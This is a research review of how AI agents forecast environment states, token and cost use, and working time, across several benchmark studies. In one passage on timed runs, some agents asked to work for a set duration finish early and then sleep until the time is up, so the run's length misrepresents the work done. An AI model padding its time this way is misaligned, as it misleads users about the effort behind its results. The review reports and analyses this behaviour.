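Most working agents operate in environments that are more like office software and websites than mazes. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo et al., 2025) tested three models on tasks from the benchmarks OSWorld, which uses desktop programs, and WebArena, which uses working copies of websites. The models were Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now several generations old.

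In the short-term test, each model saw a web page and an action and chose which of two similar pages would come next. The models chose correctly 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the longer-term test, each model wrote a plan for a whole task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each plan, including its own, matched the procedure in the software's documentation. Only 50% to 65% of the plans matched, but 85% to 95% did when the models first received relevant documentation.

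The two tests differ in more than lead time. Picking one of two pages is easier than writing a procedure from scratch, so some of the drop may come from the harder task rather than from looking further ahead. The second test also had only 40 tasks, and the judge marked plans against the same kind of documentation that the models had read, which would make the improvement look larger.

The size of the gain still suggests that the models often lacked specific facts about the software. In one example from the paper, an agent must insert a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. Without documentation, the agent loses that position and gets stuck, but with documentation it uses the "Insert Image" command and keeps its place. A missing fact like this undermines every prediction that depends on it, and the agent can't fill the gap by reasoning more carefully about later steps.

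Mei and colleagues also varied lead time more directly, by having agents simulate one to four steps ahead before choosing each action, and measured how many tasks they completed. Without documentation, success stopped improving after two simulated steps and then declined, while with documentation it peaked at about three. The retrieved facts therefore added roughly one useful step, a modest extension given how much they improved the written plans.

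For tasks with no suitable documentation, the researchers generated guides from records of earlier runs. Simulation alone had almost no effect on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest and strongest model they tried, which completed 46.4% of the OSWorld tasks with it and 45.8% without it. Simulating with guides raised the figure to 49.3%.

### Simulators that agents can consult

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when given an accurate simulator. They used nine models that accept images. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving through rooms, controlling a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. At each turn, the agent could either act or try an action in the simulator first. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were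 always correct.

Many agents rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it at least once in 21% of tasks, GPT-4o in 18% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%, but GPT-5-mini did so in 61% and Llama-4-Maverick in nearly all. The models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. On these questions, GPT-5 never used it, and five of the other models used it less than 2% of the time.

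Access to a perfect simulator seldom improved the results. Average success on the agent tasks rose by one point for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5-mini, didn't change for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and fell for the other six models. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator most, dropped from 35% to 27%. There were larger gains in individual cases, such as GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. When agents had to simulate every action before taking it, their average performance on each of the four tasks was worse than with no simulator.

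Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the reasons. Some agents repeatedly simulated and replanned without making progress. Others misread the result or used the simulator only to confirm an earlier guess. In the picture questions, vague requests often produced ambiguous images, which misled the agent further. Because a language model assigned the labels, they are more useful as a list of possible failures than as a count of how often each occurs.

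Two things make the harm harder to interpret. Success was lower in tasks where the agent called the simulator more often, but agents may simply ask for help more when a task is hard. Also, in the paper's procedure, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, as a real action does. An agent that must simulate every action first would have about half as many turns left for acting, which might explain part of the drop. Neither point explains why agents with an exact copy of their environment so often left it unused. Because they did, better predictions alone would not have been enough for these models.

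### Recorded actions and chosen ones

Most of these rollouts use a fixed list of actions. Lambert and colleagues supplied the actions in advance, and the five-step Diplomacy tests and the PatchWorld tests took them from records of real play. These experiments therefore do not test an agent's forecasts of its own later choices.

Recorded actions also give the model hints, because the people or agents who chose them could see the real situation. An order in Diplomacy includes a unit and its location, so a list of everybody's orders reveals much of the true board, even to a model that has lost track of it. Likewise, the command "take mug 1 from shelf 2" reveals the mug's location to a model simulating a household. The model can use these hints to correct its own mistakes. An agent planning alone doesn't have them, so tests with recorded actions probably understate how quickly its forecasts would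 go wrong.

Ni and colleagues ran another Diplomacy experiment that avoided this problem. DipNet, acting as the agent, played ten phases of a game simulated by the language model, choosing each order based on the simulated board. The researchers then replayed its orders in the real game against opponents who could respond. A run succeeded if DipNet finished with at least as many supply centers (the territories players fight over) as it had at the start.

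When Qwen3-8B simulated the game without seeing the opponents' orders, the plans succeeded 83% of the time in its simulation but 42% of the time when replayed in the real game. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 84% and 40%. The simulated opponents were evidently much easier to beat than the real ones. Most of this gap disappeared when the language model also received the opponents' orders, with Qwen3-8B's figures changing to 56% in simulation and 51% in the real game. DipNet succeeded in 65% of games when it played normally and saw the true board before each move, so planning from simulated boards lowered the success rate whether or not the language model saw the opponents' orders.

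Choosing between options can also make forecasts too optimistic. As the agent used a language model to compare more possible moves, up to 32, the predicted gain from its chosen move kept rising but the actual gain did not. An agent that picks the option with the best forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too high. This error can't appear in a test with actions fixed in advance.

Letting a simulator look at the real system can help a great deal. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can read real files and databases, but not change them, while it predicts what an imagined action would do. The agent chooses a sequence of actions inside this simulator, and the researchers then measure whether those actions succeed in the real environment. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, GPT-5.4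 with one simulated attempt per task succeeded on 82% of the easiest tasks, compared with 21% when the simulator predicted from a fixed description. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded on 38%, compared with 2%.

However, the simulator can check only the present state of the files. If the agent has imagined deleting a record, the record is still in the files, so the simulator has to account for the deletion without being able to check it. The longer the imagined sequence, the more such changes the simulator must track.

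## Replayed runs: predicting the tokens and money a task will need

Researchers can study forecasts of the tokens or money a task still needs by replaying recorded runs and comparing each forecast with what the rest of the run used. This method doesn't require building a simulator.

### Why the bill is hard to predict

An error in predicting the number of calls causes a larger error in predicting the bill, because each call re-reads the context. Suppose the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000. Twenty calls read 10,000 + 12,000 + … + 48,000 = 580,000 input tokens, and thirty calls read 1,170,000. An agent that expected twenty calls and needed thirty would have predicted about half the input tokens it used, even if it judged the size of every call correctly.

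Caching reduces the effect of extra calls on the price but doesn't remove it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million tokens of new input and $0.125 per million of cached input. (This is a separate study from *PatchWorld*, whose first author is also named Bai.) At those prices, and with perfect caching, the input costs about 13 cents for twenty calls and 22 cents for thirty. The bill rises by three quarters while the token count doubles.

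Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and pass the project's tests. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a model in a conversation about code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest part of the bill at every stage, despite its low price per token.

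In one run that the researchers traced call by call, the cost of re-reading rose slowly and steadily. The jumps in cost came when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts. A forecaster can therefore easily calculate the cost of re-reading from the number of calls and the amount of text each will add, but both depend on what the agent finds and decides along the way.

The same agent can also spend very different amounts on the same task. Bai and colleagues compared runs in 4,000 sets, each containing four runs by one model on one task. On average, the most expensive run in a set used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but the largest gap was 30 times. The factor of two is the relevant figure for budgeting a typical job, with a small chance of a much larger difference.

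Even a twofold difference between runs of the same task limits how accurate a forecast made before the start can be. If one run will use a million tokens and another two million, a forecast of 1.33 million is off by a third in both cases, and any other forecast would be further off for at least one of them. The spread was also widest on the most expensive tasks, where a user would most want a reliable forecast.

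Human judgments of difficulty predict token use only weakly. Experts estimated how long each fix in the benchmark would take a professional developer, and the rank correlation between their estimates and token use was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Of the tasks estimated at more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task estimated at under fifteen minutes.

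Part of the reason is that expensive runs often contain wasted work. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the agents in the more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. An agent that wrongly expects to succeed will therefore also tend to underestimate how many tokens it will need.

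### Forecasts before the start

To test forecasts, Bai and colleagues gave each agent the same task and tools but told it to estimate how many tokens the fix would use instead of attempting it. The agent could first read the code and run the existing tests. It then estimated input and output tokens separately for each stage of the work.

The researchers scored the forecasts by their correlation with real use, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The best result was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens. For input tokens, which account for most of the cost, the best was Kimi-K2's 0.38. A correlation of 0.39 means the forecasts account for about 15% of the variation in use between tasks. Such forecasts can pick out some of the jobs likely to be expensive, but they are far too imprecise for quoting a price.

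All eight models also underestimated their token use. Correlation doesn't measure this, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Scaling the forecasts up would not have fixed them either, because the input-token forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use rose into the millions. A factor that corrects the forecasts for small jobs would leave those for large jobs too low.

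One possible cause was the prompt's worked example, which gave an estimate of 1.27 million tokens. The agents might have stayed close to that number whatever the task. When Bai and colleagues removed the example, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reliably produced estimates. Both underestimated by more than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, which suggests the example had been improving their estimates.

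These forecasts also cost money. Estimating cost Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 more than twice as much as doing the task. It cost Sonnet 4.5 about a third as much as the task, and GPT-5.2 less than 6% as much. Among these models, spending more on the estimate didn't reliably produce a better one.

### Forecasts at every turn

An agent partway through a job has seen the code, the test results and its own mistakes, so it ought to forecast better than it could at the start. Lin and colleagues tested this with five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They used four environments:

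- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, in which the agent answers questions by searching for several linked facts, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, the coding benchmark, with up to 160 turns.
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics distributor built from a real company's sales data, in which the agent has to reach a cash target within limits on weeks, storage space and dollars spent.

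At every turn of a recorded run except the last, the researchers gave the same model the history so far, the resources used at each turn and the overall limit. The model had to answer with either a range for the amount still needed or the word "impossible".

They scored the two kinds of answer separately. Any range counted as a prediction that the run would succeed, and they compared that prediction with what happened. They scored the ranges only on runs that succeeded, using the product of coverage and tightness described earlier. An answer of "impossible" scored zero on those runs.

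Most of the ranges missed the true amount. On SWE-bench, the share that contained it was 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Opus, 23% for Gemini, 22% for Sonnet and 6.5% for Qwen. The prompt asked for ranges as tight as possible that still covered the true value, but it didn't name a confidence level, so there is no stated probability to compare these figures with.

Ranges that missed were more often too low than too high at every stage of the run. Lin and colleagues report this for all 20 model-environment pairs, although they write "most" in one caption. Within an environment, the weaker models underestimated more.

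This helps to explain the low guesses before the start. The models more likely guessed low because they forecast a run in which nothing goes wrong than because they lacked information about token use. Surprises usually add work, as with the repeated edits in expensive coding runs, so such a forecast will be too low most of the time. The coding agents might also have forgotten that each call re-reads the context, but that wouldn't explain why Lin and colleagues still found the bias when they counted only new tokens at each turn. A lack of spending data can't explain it either, because they gave the models a record of past spending.

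The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their forecasts still implied that success was possible after 60% of the budget had been used. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Some of that delay may be reasonable. A run can have a good chance of success at the halfway point and fail later through bad luck, and the scoring then marks the earlier answer as wrong. The format also doesn't let a model express a 40% chance. A better test would ask for a probability at each turn, as studies of agents' confidence in success do. Still, the models almost never raised a false alarm on the coding tasks, which suggests they could have given up on more failing runs without stopping many good ones.

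It is less clear whether the yes-or-no forecasts improved as the runs went on. Lin and colleagues compared answers at the first turn with answers pooled over all turns, using a score that averages how well a model identifies successes and failures. Gemini's pooled score on Sokoban was 22 points higher than its first-turn score, while Qwen's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower. But the pooled score also gives long runs more weight than the first-turn score does, because they contribute more turns. A better test would follow the same runs from beginning to end.

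The researchers compared the Warehouse forecasts with a simple rule that assumes the average use per turn so far will continue. The models usually beat this rule on storage space, especially early in the run, but the rule was often just as good on dollars spent. Storage depends on when goods arrive and leave, which an agent can partly foresee from the orders it has placed.

Lin and colleagues conclude that agents' success at tasks is weakly linked to how well they predict the tokens and money a task will need. They report a correlation of 0.35, but attach that figure to three different pairs of measures. A direct calculation from their results table gives a correlation of 0.44 between success rate and the share of predicted ranges that contain the true amount, across the 15 pairs of model and environment that have a success rate. The correlation falls to about zero without Qwen, the weakest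 agent in all three environments. The data therefore give no sign that, among the four stronger models, those that did better at the tasks also made better predictions, though twelve points from three very different environments can't settle the question.

### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using an easier version of Sokoban with one box. They first trained it on correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for predicting narrow ranges that contained the true amount.

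The model easily learned to judge whether a run would succeed. Before training, it was right 25.5% of the time on a test set split equally between possible and impossible cases, worse than if it had always given the same answer. Training on correct answers alone raised this to about 90%. The researchers infer that the model already had the ability and mostly needed to learn how to give its answer.

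The ranges improved less. After both stages of training, the share that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to 47%, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28%. That share reached about 90% or more when the researchers instead trained the model to answer with the true value plus or minus 1,000 tokens. But the middle of those ranges was typically off by 170% or more, and a range 2,000 tokens wide gives very little information about a job with a 2,500-token limit.

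The same small model, trained separately for each of the other environments, reached 57% coverage on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse costs. On SWE-bench, the closest of the four to the work of real coding agents, it never produced a range that the researchers could score. When trained in one environment and tested in another, the model kept only 17% to 36% of the reward. It seems to have learned mostly how many tokens or how much money a particular kind of task needs.

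Reinforcement learning without the first stage failed. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, or to give a single number where the task required a range.

### Stopping at the first "impossible"

An imprecise forecast can still be useful. Lin and colleagues used the recorded runs to test a rule that stops a run as soon as the model outputs "impossible". Depending on the model, the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

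Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose a user runs 100 jobs at a million tokens each and 40 fail. Saving half the tokens on the failures saves 20 million. If the rule also stops three jobs that would have succeeded, the user saves about seven million tokens for each success lost. That is a good trade if the user can rerun those jobs cheaply, but a bad one if each success is worth much more than seven million tokens.

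The averages also hide large differences between environments:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, lowest to highest of five models | False alarms, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 |
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 2 |

Warehouse accounts for the largest savings and 97% of the false alarms. Its failures are partly artificial because the task has no natural pass mark. The researchers made half the cases unreachable by drawing cash targets and budgets at random until the recorded run failed to meet them. Some of those targets may have been obviously out of reach from early on. Most Search-R1 runs finish within a few turns, which leaves little to save.

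The coding results are probably the best guide for working agents. In that sample, the rule stopped 44 of the 125 failed runs, or about a third, and none of the successful ones.

### A forecaster outside the agent

Ouyang and colleagues trained decision trees on completed runs, then compared the trees' predictions with the agents' own estimates for the same runs. This comparison can show whether the agents missed something in their own history. The researchers collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks, using six models and two harnesses.

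The table shows the average error for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The first row is for a forecaster that ignores the run and always predicts the median of past runs. The average run used 476,000 tokens in total, and an average of 286,000 remained at the later forecasts.

| Forecaster | Error at the start | Error after each call | Error at the start, as share of total | Error after each call, as share of remainder |
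|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 | 38% | 45% |
| The agent itself | 152,000 | 126,000 | 32% | 44% |
| Trees of Ouyang and colleagues | 144,000 | 80,000 | 30% | 28% |

Averaged over all models and four sets of tasks, the trees' error at the start was 2% higher than that of the best competing method in each case. A model trained on past runs also did poorly, so much of the cost was probably unpredictable at that point. This fits the large differences between repeated runs of the same task.

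Once the agent had made some calls, the trees' average error was 28% below that of the best competing method. Their most useful inputs included the size of the latest call, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent calls without progress. In one code-repair run, the forecast of the total rose when a check failed and fell again after a workaround passed. All of this information was in the run's history, but the agents made poor use of it.

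The agent's error fell from 152,000 tokens to 126,000, but as a share of the tokens left to forecast, it rose from 32% to 44%. The trees' error fell by 44%, but this was also mostly because the average amount left to forecast fell by 40%.

Measuring the error in tokens can also be justified. The number of tokens already spent is known, so an error in forecasting the remainder is the same error in the total. An agent that repeated its first forecast of the total would still be off by 152,000 tokens, and this agent did somewhat better.

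Comparing the forecasts with the median avoids the problem, because the median's target shrinks too. GPT-5.4's error was 15% below the median's at the start, but only 3% below it for forecasts made after each call. On these coding tasks, all six models' forecasts got worse relative to the median, which ignores the run, as evidence accumulated. Their advantage fell from between 12% and 22% at the start to between 2% and 13% later. The trees' advantage over the median grew for every model, from between 8% and 32% to between 30% and 54%.

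The test may have been harder for the agents than necessary. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The agents could explore the files with their tools when forecasting before a run began, but for later forecasts they had only the record of the run. The trees had also been trained on similar runs, while the agents had no past runs to consult. Nobody has yet tested whether an agent would forecast as well as the trees if it could look up how many tokens and how much money comparable jobs had used.

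The trees' ranges were also better, partly because of the widening step described earlier, which the agents' ranges didn't receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked for 90% ranges on tasks that GPT-5.4 had attempted repeatedly. At the start, the trees' ranges contained the true total 82% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agent's, but they were on average more than twice as wide. After each call, the trees' ranges contained the true total 91% of the time and the agent's 77%. A user with a record of past jobs could apply the same widening step to an agent's ranges.

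This outside forecaster depends on having relevant past runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on nine kinds of assistant task and tested it on a tenth. Its error after each call was 47% higher than the agent's own, but with 20 example tasks of the tenth kind, it was 15% lower than the agent's. The forecaster also needs runs from the same harness. Trees trained on runs from one harness and tested on the other beat the median of past runs by only 4%, compared with 25% when trained on runs from the harness they were tested on. For an unfamiliar kind of task, the agent's own estimate may be the best available.

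Testing on longer tasks increased the error less. When the researchers trained the trees on the shorter four fifths of the coding tasks and tested them on the longest fifth, the error after each call was 7% higher than with a random split but still 27% lower than the agent's own. That is encouraging for long tasks, but the runs in this collection were short. A typical GPT-5.4 coding run had about 20 calls and took just over two minutes. The researchers also turned off compaction in both harnesses, so the results don't cover runs in which compaction suddenly shrinks the context and lowers the cost of each later call.

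Forecasts from the trees can also help decide when to stop a run. In a replay of 288 GPT-5.4 coding runs, stopping rules based on these forecasts used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed limit while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. But a run could reach its end without solving the task, so this doesn't show that the rules let the successful runs finish.

### Showing agents a running budget

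A much simpler method is to tell the agent how much of its budget is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a short notice after every tool result, giving the number of tool calls used and remaining. They limited tool calls rather than tokens, partly because they considered it impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for work with many steps.

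With a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks without the notice and 55.4% with it, making about 46 calls per task either way. With a limit of 70, the notice raised the rate from 63% to 70%. An agent with the notice and a limit of 50 did slightly better than one with no notice and a limit of 60.

The gain probably came about because the limit had been cutting off unfinished work. An agent that can see it has five calls left can stop exploring and submit the fix it has. This would also explain why the gain was smaller when the limit was 70 calls, which fewer runs would reach.

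Agents with a generous limit on web searches stopped too soon. When Liu and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 searches per question on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, it used 14 on average and answered 12.6% correctly. The notice raised this to 14.6%. With the notice and a limit of only ten searches and ten page visits, the agent answered 12.8% correctly, about the same as an agent without the notice and with ten times the limit, and cost 31% less.

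These gains may not all come from the running count. At the start of each run, the notice also included advice on how to use the tools when the budget was high, medium or low. An agent without the notice had neither, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

They measured how well agents used a budget and didn't ask them to forecast anything, so a better success rate here is not evidence of better forecasts. The models Lin and colleagues tested could see both their limit and their use so far, but still underestimated what they would need. A running budget shows an agent how much it has left, but the agent still has to estimate the remaining work to decide whether that is enough. On the coding runs, a model trained on similar jobs made that estimate better than the agents themselves.

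## Timed runs: predicting and controlling working time

How long a job takes depends partly on the speed of the hardware running the model, which the model has no access to. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through a provider's servers with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

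Since the model has no internal clock, the agent has to infer the time from clues in its context. Test reports contain lines such as "Finished in 2.34s", and file listings include dates, so an agent can subtract an earlier date from a later one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found clues like these in every log they examined, and many agents searched their own logs for them. But the model gets no new clues while it is reasoning between tool calls, and that reasoning can take many minutes.

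### Forecasts before the start

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's AgentTime consists of 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from its compiled version. They tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. In one session, they asked the agent how many minutes a task would take it. In a separate session, they gave it the same task with no time limit and timed it from outside until it stopped. (This is the agent's own working time, not the human working time that other studies use to measure a task's difficulty.)

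| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical miss | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Average forecast relative to actual time | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | about 3 times |
| Slope (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.78–0.99) | 1.12 (0.97–1.29) | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) |

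The typical miss counts high and low forecasts alike, so forecasts of 5 and 20 minutes for a 10-minute run both miss by a factor of two. In the fifth row of the table, high and low forecasts cancel, leaving only the consistent bias. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would remove its bias. For Fable and Astra, most of the error is scatter in both directions, which no fixed correction can remove.

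People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a habit known as the planning fallacy. These agents made the opposite mistake.

The slope shows whether forecasts keep pace with the length of the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log(forecast) = *a* + *b* × log(actual time),

where *b* is the slope. Suppose one task takes 100 times as long as another. With a slope of 1, the average forecast is also 100 times as long, so an agent that overestimates short tasks threefold overestimates long ones threefold too. With a slope of 0.89, the forecast is only 60 times as long, and with 1.12 it is 174 times as long. Two of the three intervals include 1. Fable's lies just below it, which means its overestimates were, if anything, smaller on longer tasks. The forecasts were all made before the start, so a longer task also meant a longer lead time, and the proportional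 bias did not clearly grow with it.

This result is narrow. The slope describes the average forecast at each length, and the scatter around that average could still grow as tasks get longer. Half the tasks took each agent 13 minutes or less, so the result depends mostly on short runs. The suite also mixes very different kinds of work. An agent could get a slope near 1 by knowing that a science question takes less time than a programming project, even if it couldn't tell a short project from a long one.

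In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked two older agents, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, to forecast their working time on ProgramBench, the benchmark of programs to rebuild. Both guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and their slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19. Opus looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, close to its average forecast of 99. GPT-5.5 finished in 17.5 minutes on average and overestimated about fourfold. The newer agents may be better at forecasting, or the wider mix of tasks may have made it easier.

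In another ProgramBench experiment, giving Opus 5 and Sol more information before they started didn't consistently reduce either agent's forecast error. The researchers gave them either the task description alone, the description and documentation, or both plus a sandbox to explore. Sol's forecasts were already too long, and they got longer with more information.

The size of the bias also depends on the choice of tasks. In *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post from the same project, Sol's forecasts for successful runs were 9.9 times too high, compared with about three times in the later study. The earlier suite had 60 questions from one science quiz, while the later suite has 28, and the earlier study's overestimates were largest on short tasks.

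### Working for a requested time

AgentTime also tests whether an agent can work for as long as a user asks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents each task three times, adding an instruction to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours and changing the duration each time. The requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock at any time.

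Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, Sol by 1.77 and Fable by 2.86. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, and Fable only 4%. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It kept to the requested time much better on open-ended work, such as optimization, where there is always something left to improve.

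Forecasting and timekeeping are evidently different abilities, since Fable had the smallest forecast error of the three agents but the largest error in keeping to a requested time. An agent can keep to a requested time by checking the clock as it works and correcting any error that has built up since the last check. It can't correct a forecast made before the start in this way, and to make one it has to know how much work the task involves.

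Clock readings help an agent only if it takes them early enough. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then started counting from that reading and answered after fifteen minutes. This run was in Codex, during a test in which the researchers swapped harnesses. The swap changed the slope of each model's response to the requested duration by about 0.15, while the two models' slopes differed by about 0.7, so most of the gap between Fable and Astra comes from the models rather than the harnesses.

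An agent that finishes on time may not have worked the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that required tools. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then called a sleep command until the time was up. In 24 more, it spent the end of the run re-checking earlier work, and in only 11 was it still changing the result or running a necessary job. Fable had only four on-time runs of this kind, and it was still working at the end of all four. Re-checking can be useful, but the extra time usually didn't improve the score. Between the shortest and longest requested times, Astra's score rose on 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%.

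An agent can make almost any estimate of its working time come true by waiting. So when a user asks for an hour's work, the duration of the run is a poor measure of how much work the agent did and poor evidence of how well it forecasts.

### Judging how much time has passed

An agent can work out how long it has been running by subtracting its start time from the current time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its run had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time. With only the ordinary log, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time clues from the log, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38. Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6, which was 2.5 and 1.9 times their respective errors with the clues.

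Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, which leave little in the log to judge running time by. Without those questions, Sol's miss was 1.7, Astra's 1.4 and Fable's 2.0. On longer tasks, an agent can estimate the time from how much it did. In an earlier study, the number of events in the log correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code, but only 0.52 in Codex.

The version without time clues also lacked the model's encrypted reasoning, so some of the increase may come from losing that record of work. In 29 of 46 cases, Astra at first declined to give a number, which is arguably the right response to a log with no times in it, and answered only when the researchers asked again for a best estimate.

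An agent that can see the time may still not take it into account. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether models look something up again when enough time has passed for the old answer to be out of date. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on the paper's measure of agreement with people's choices. Specific training worked better than instructions in the prompt.

Telling agents how much time remains can still make a large difference. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate the terms of a job. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, which they could count. When the limit was in clock time, telling them how much was left raised the odds of accepting an offer more than sixfold. The agents could evidently adapt to a deadline once they knew how close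 it was.

### Older models and shorter tasks

Garikaparthi also found overestimates, with older models and much shorter tasks. On 68 tasks that mostly needed a single reply and took 1 to 90 seconds, GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high. The median estimates of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

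He then gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks that required tools, such as building a web page and debugging a small project. He reports that their estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. This is true of GPT-5 on five of the six tasks, but on the sixth its estimate was 26 times too high. All six runs took between 41 and 75 seconds.

None of GPT-4o's six estimates falls in the 5-to-10 range. On two tasks that took about ten seconds, it guessed 11 and 15 times too high. The other four ran for about ten minutes, and on three of them it guessed too low. These four runs were within seven seconds of the same length, which suggests that a time limit stopped them, so it is unknown how long they would otherwise have taken. All the support for the 5-to-10 figure comes from one model on runs of about a minute, so the AgentTime results are better evidence about agents that work for long periods.

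Garikaparthi's comparison of task pairs is more useful for explaining the errors. He chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 correctly picked the longer task in only two. It seems to have judged time by how difficult a task sounded. Some pairs differed by less than a second, though, so this is suggestive at best.

### Low on tokens, high on time

Agents tend to overestimate how long tasks will take, but Bai and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found that they tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use. The studies of time and of tokens used different tasks and mostly different models, which may explain some of the contrast. But GPT-5 underestimated tokens in Bai and colleagues' coding tasks and overestimated time in Garikaparthi's shorter ones, so a single model can make both errors.

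An agent can underestimate its tokens and overestimate its time in the same run if it also misjudges its speed or never converts tokens into time. Suppose an agent writes 30,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second and spends almost no time on tools, so the run takes just over six minutes. If it expected to write 15,000 tokens and take 19 minutes, its token forecast was half the real count and its time forecast was three times the real duration. Together, the forecasts imply a speed of 13 tokens a second, a sixth of the real one.

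One possible explanation is that models learn durations from text about human work. Martin Monperrus argues this in the commentary *coding agents sense of time*, pointing to the many project plans and blog posts that record how long a person took to build a feature. He cites a case in which Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day. People have written much less about how many tokens a job takes, so an agent may have to forecast token use from the steps it imagines, which tend to leave out surprises.

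Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested part of this idea by asking agents to estimate a skilled professional's working time as well as their own. Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%. The agents were therefore not just repeating human durations, but they may have started from them and shortened them too little, especially on short tasks, where they expected to be no faster than a person. Testing whether the training text causes the bias would require comparing models trained on different text, which has not been done.

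Fast serving could also explain why models overestimate time. If a model's idea of its speed comes from slower systems, its time forecasts will be too high even when its token forecasts are too low. The earlier AgentTime post says that models tend to underestimate their generation speed but gives no measurements. In the later paper, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention assumptions about speed as a possible source of time estimates but say their experiments can't settle the matter.

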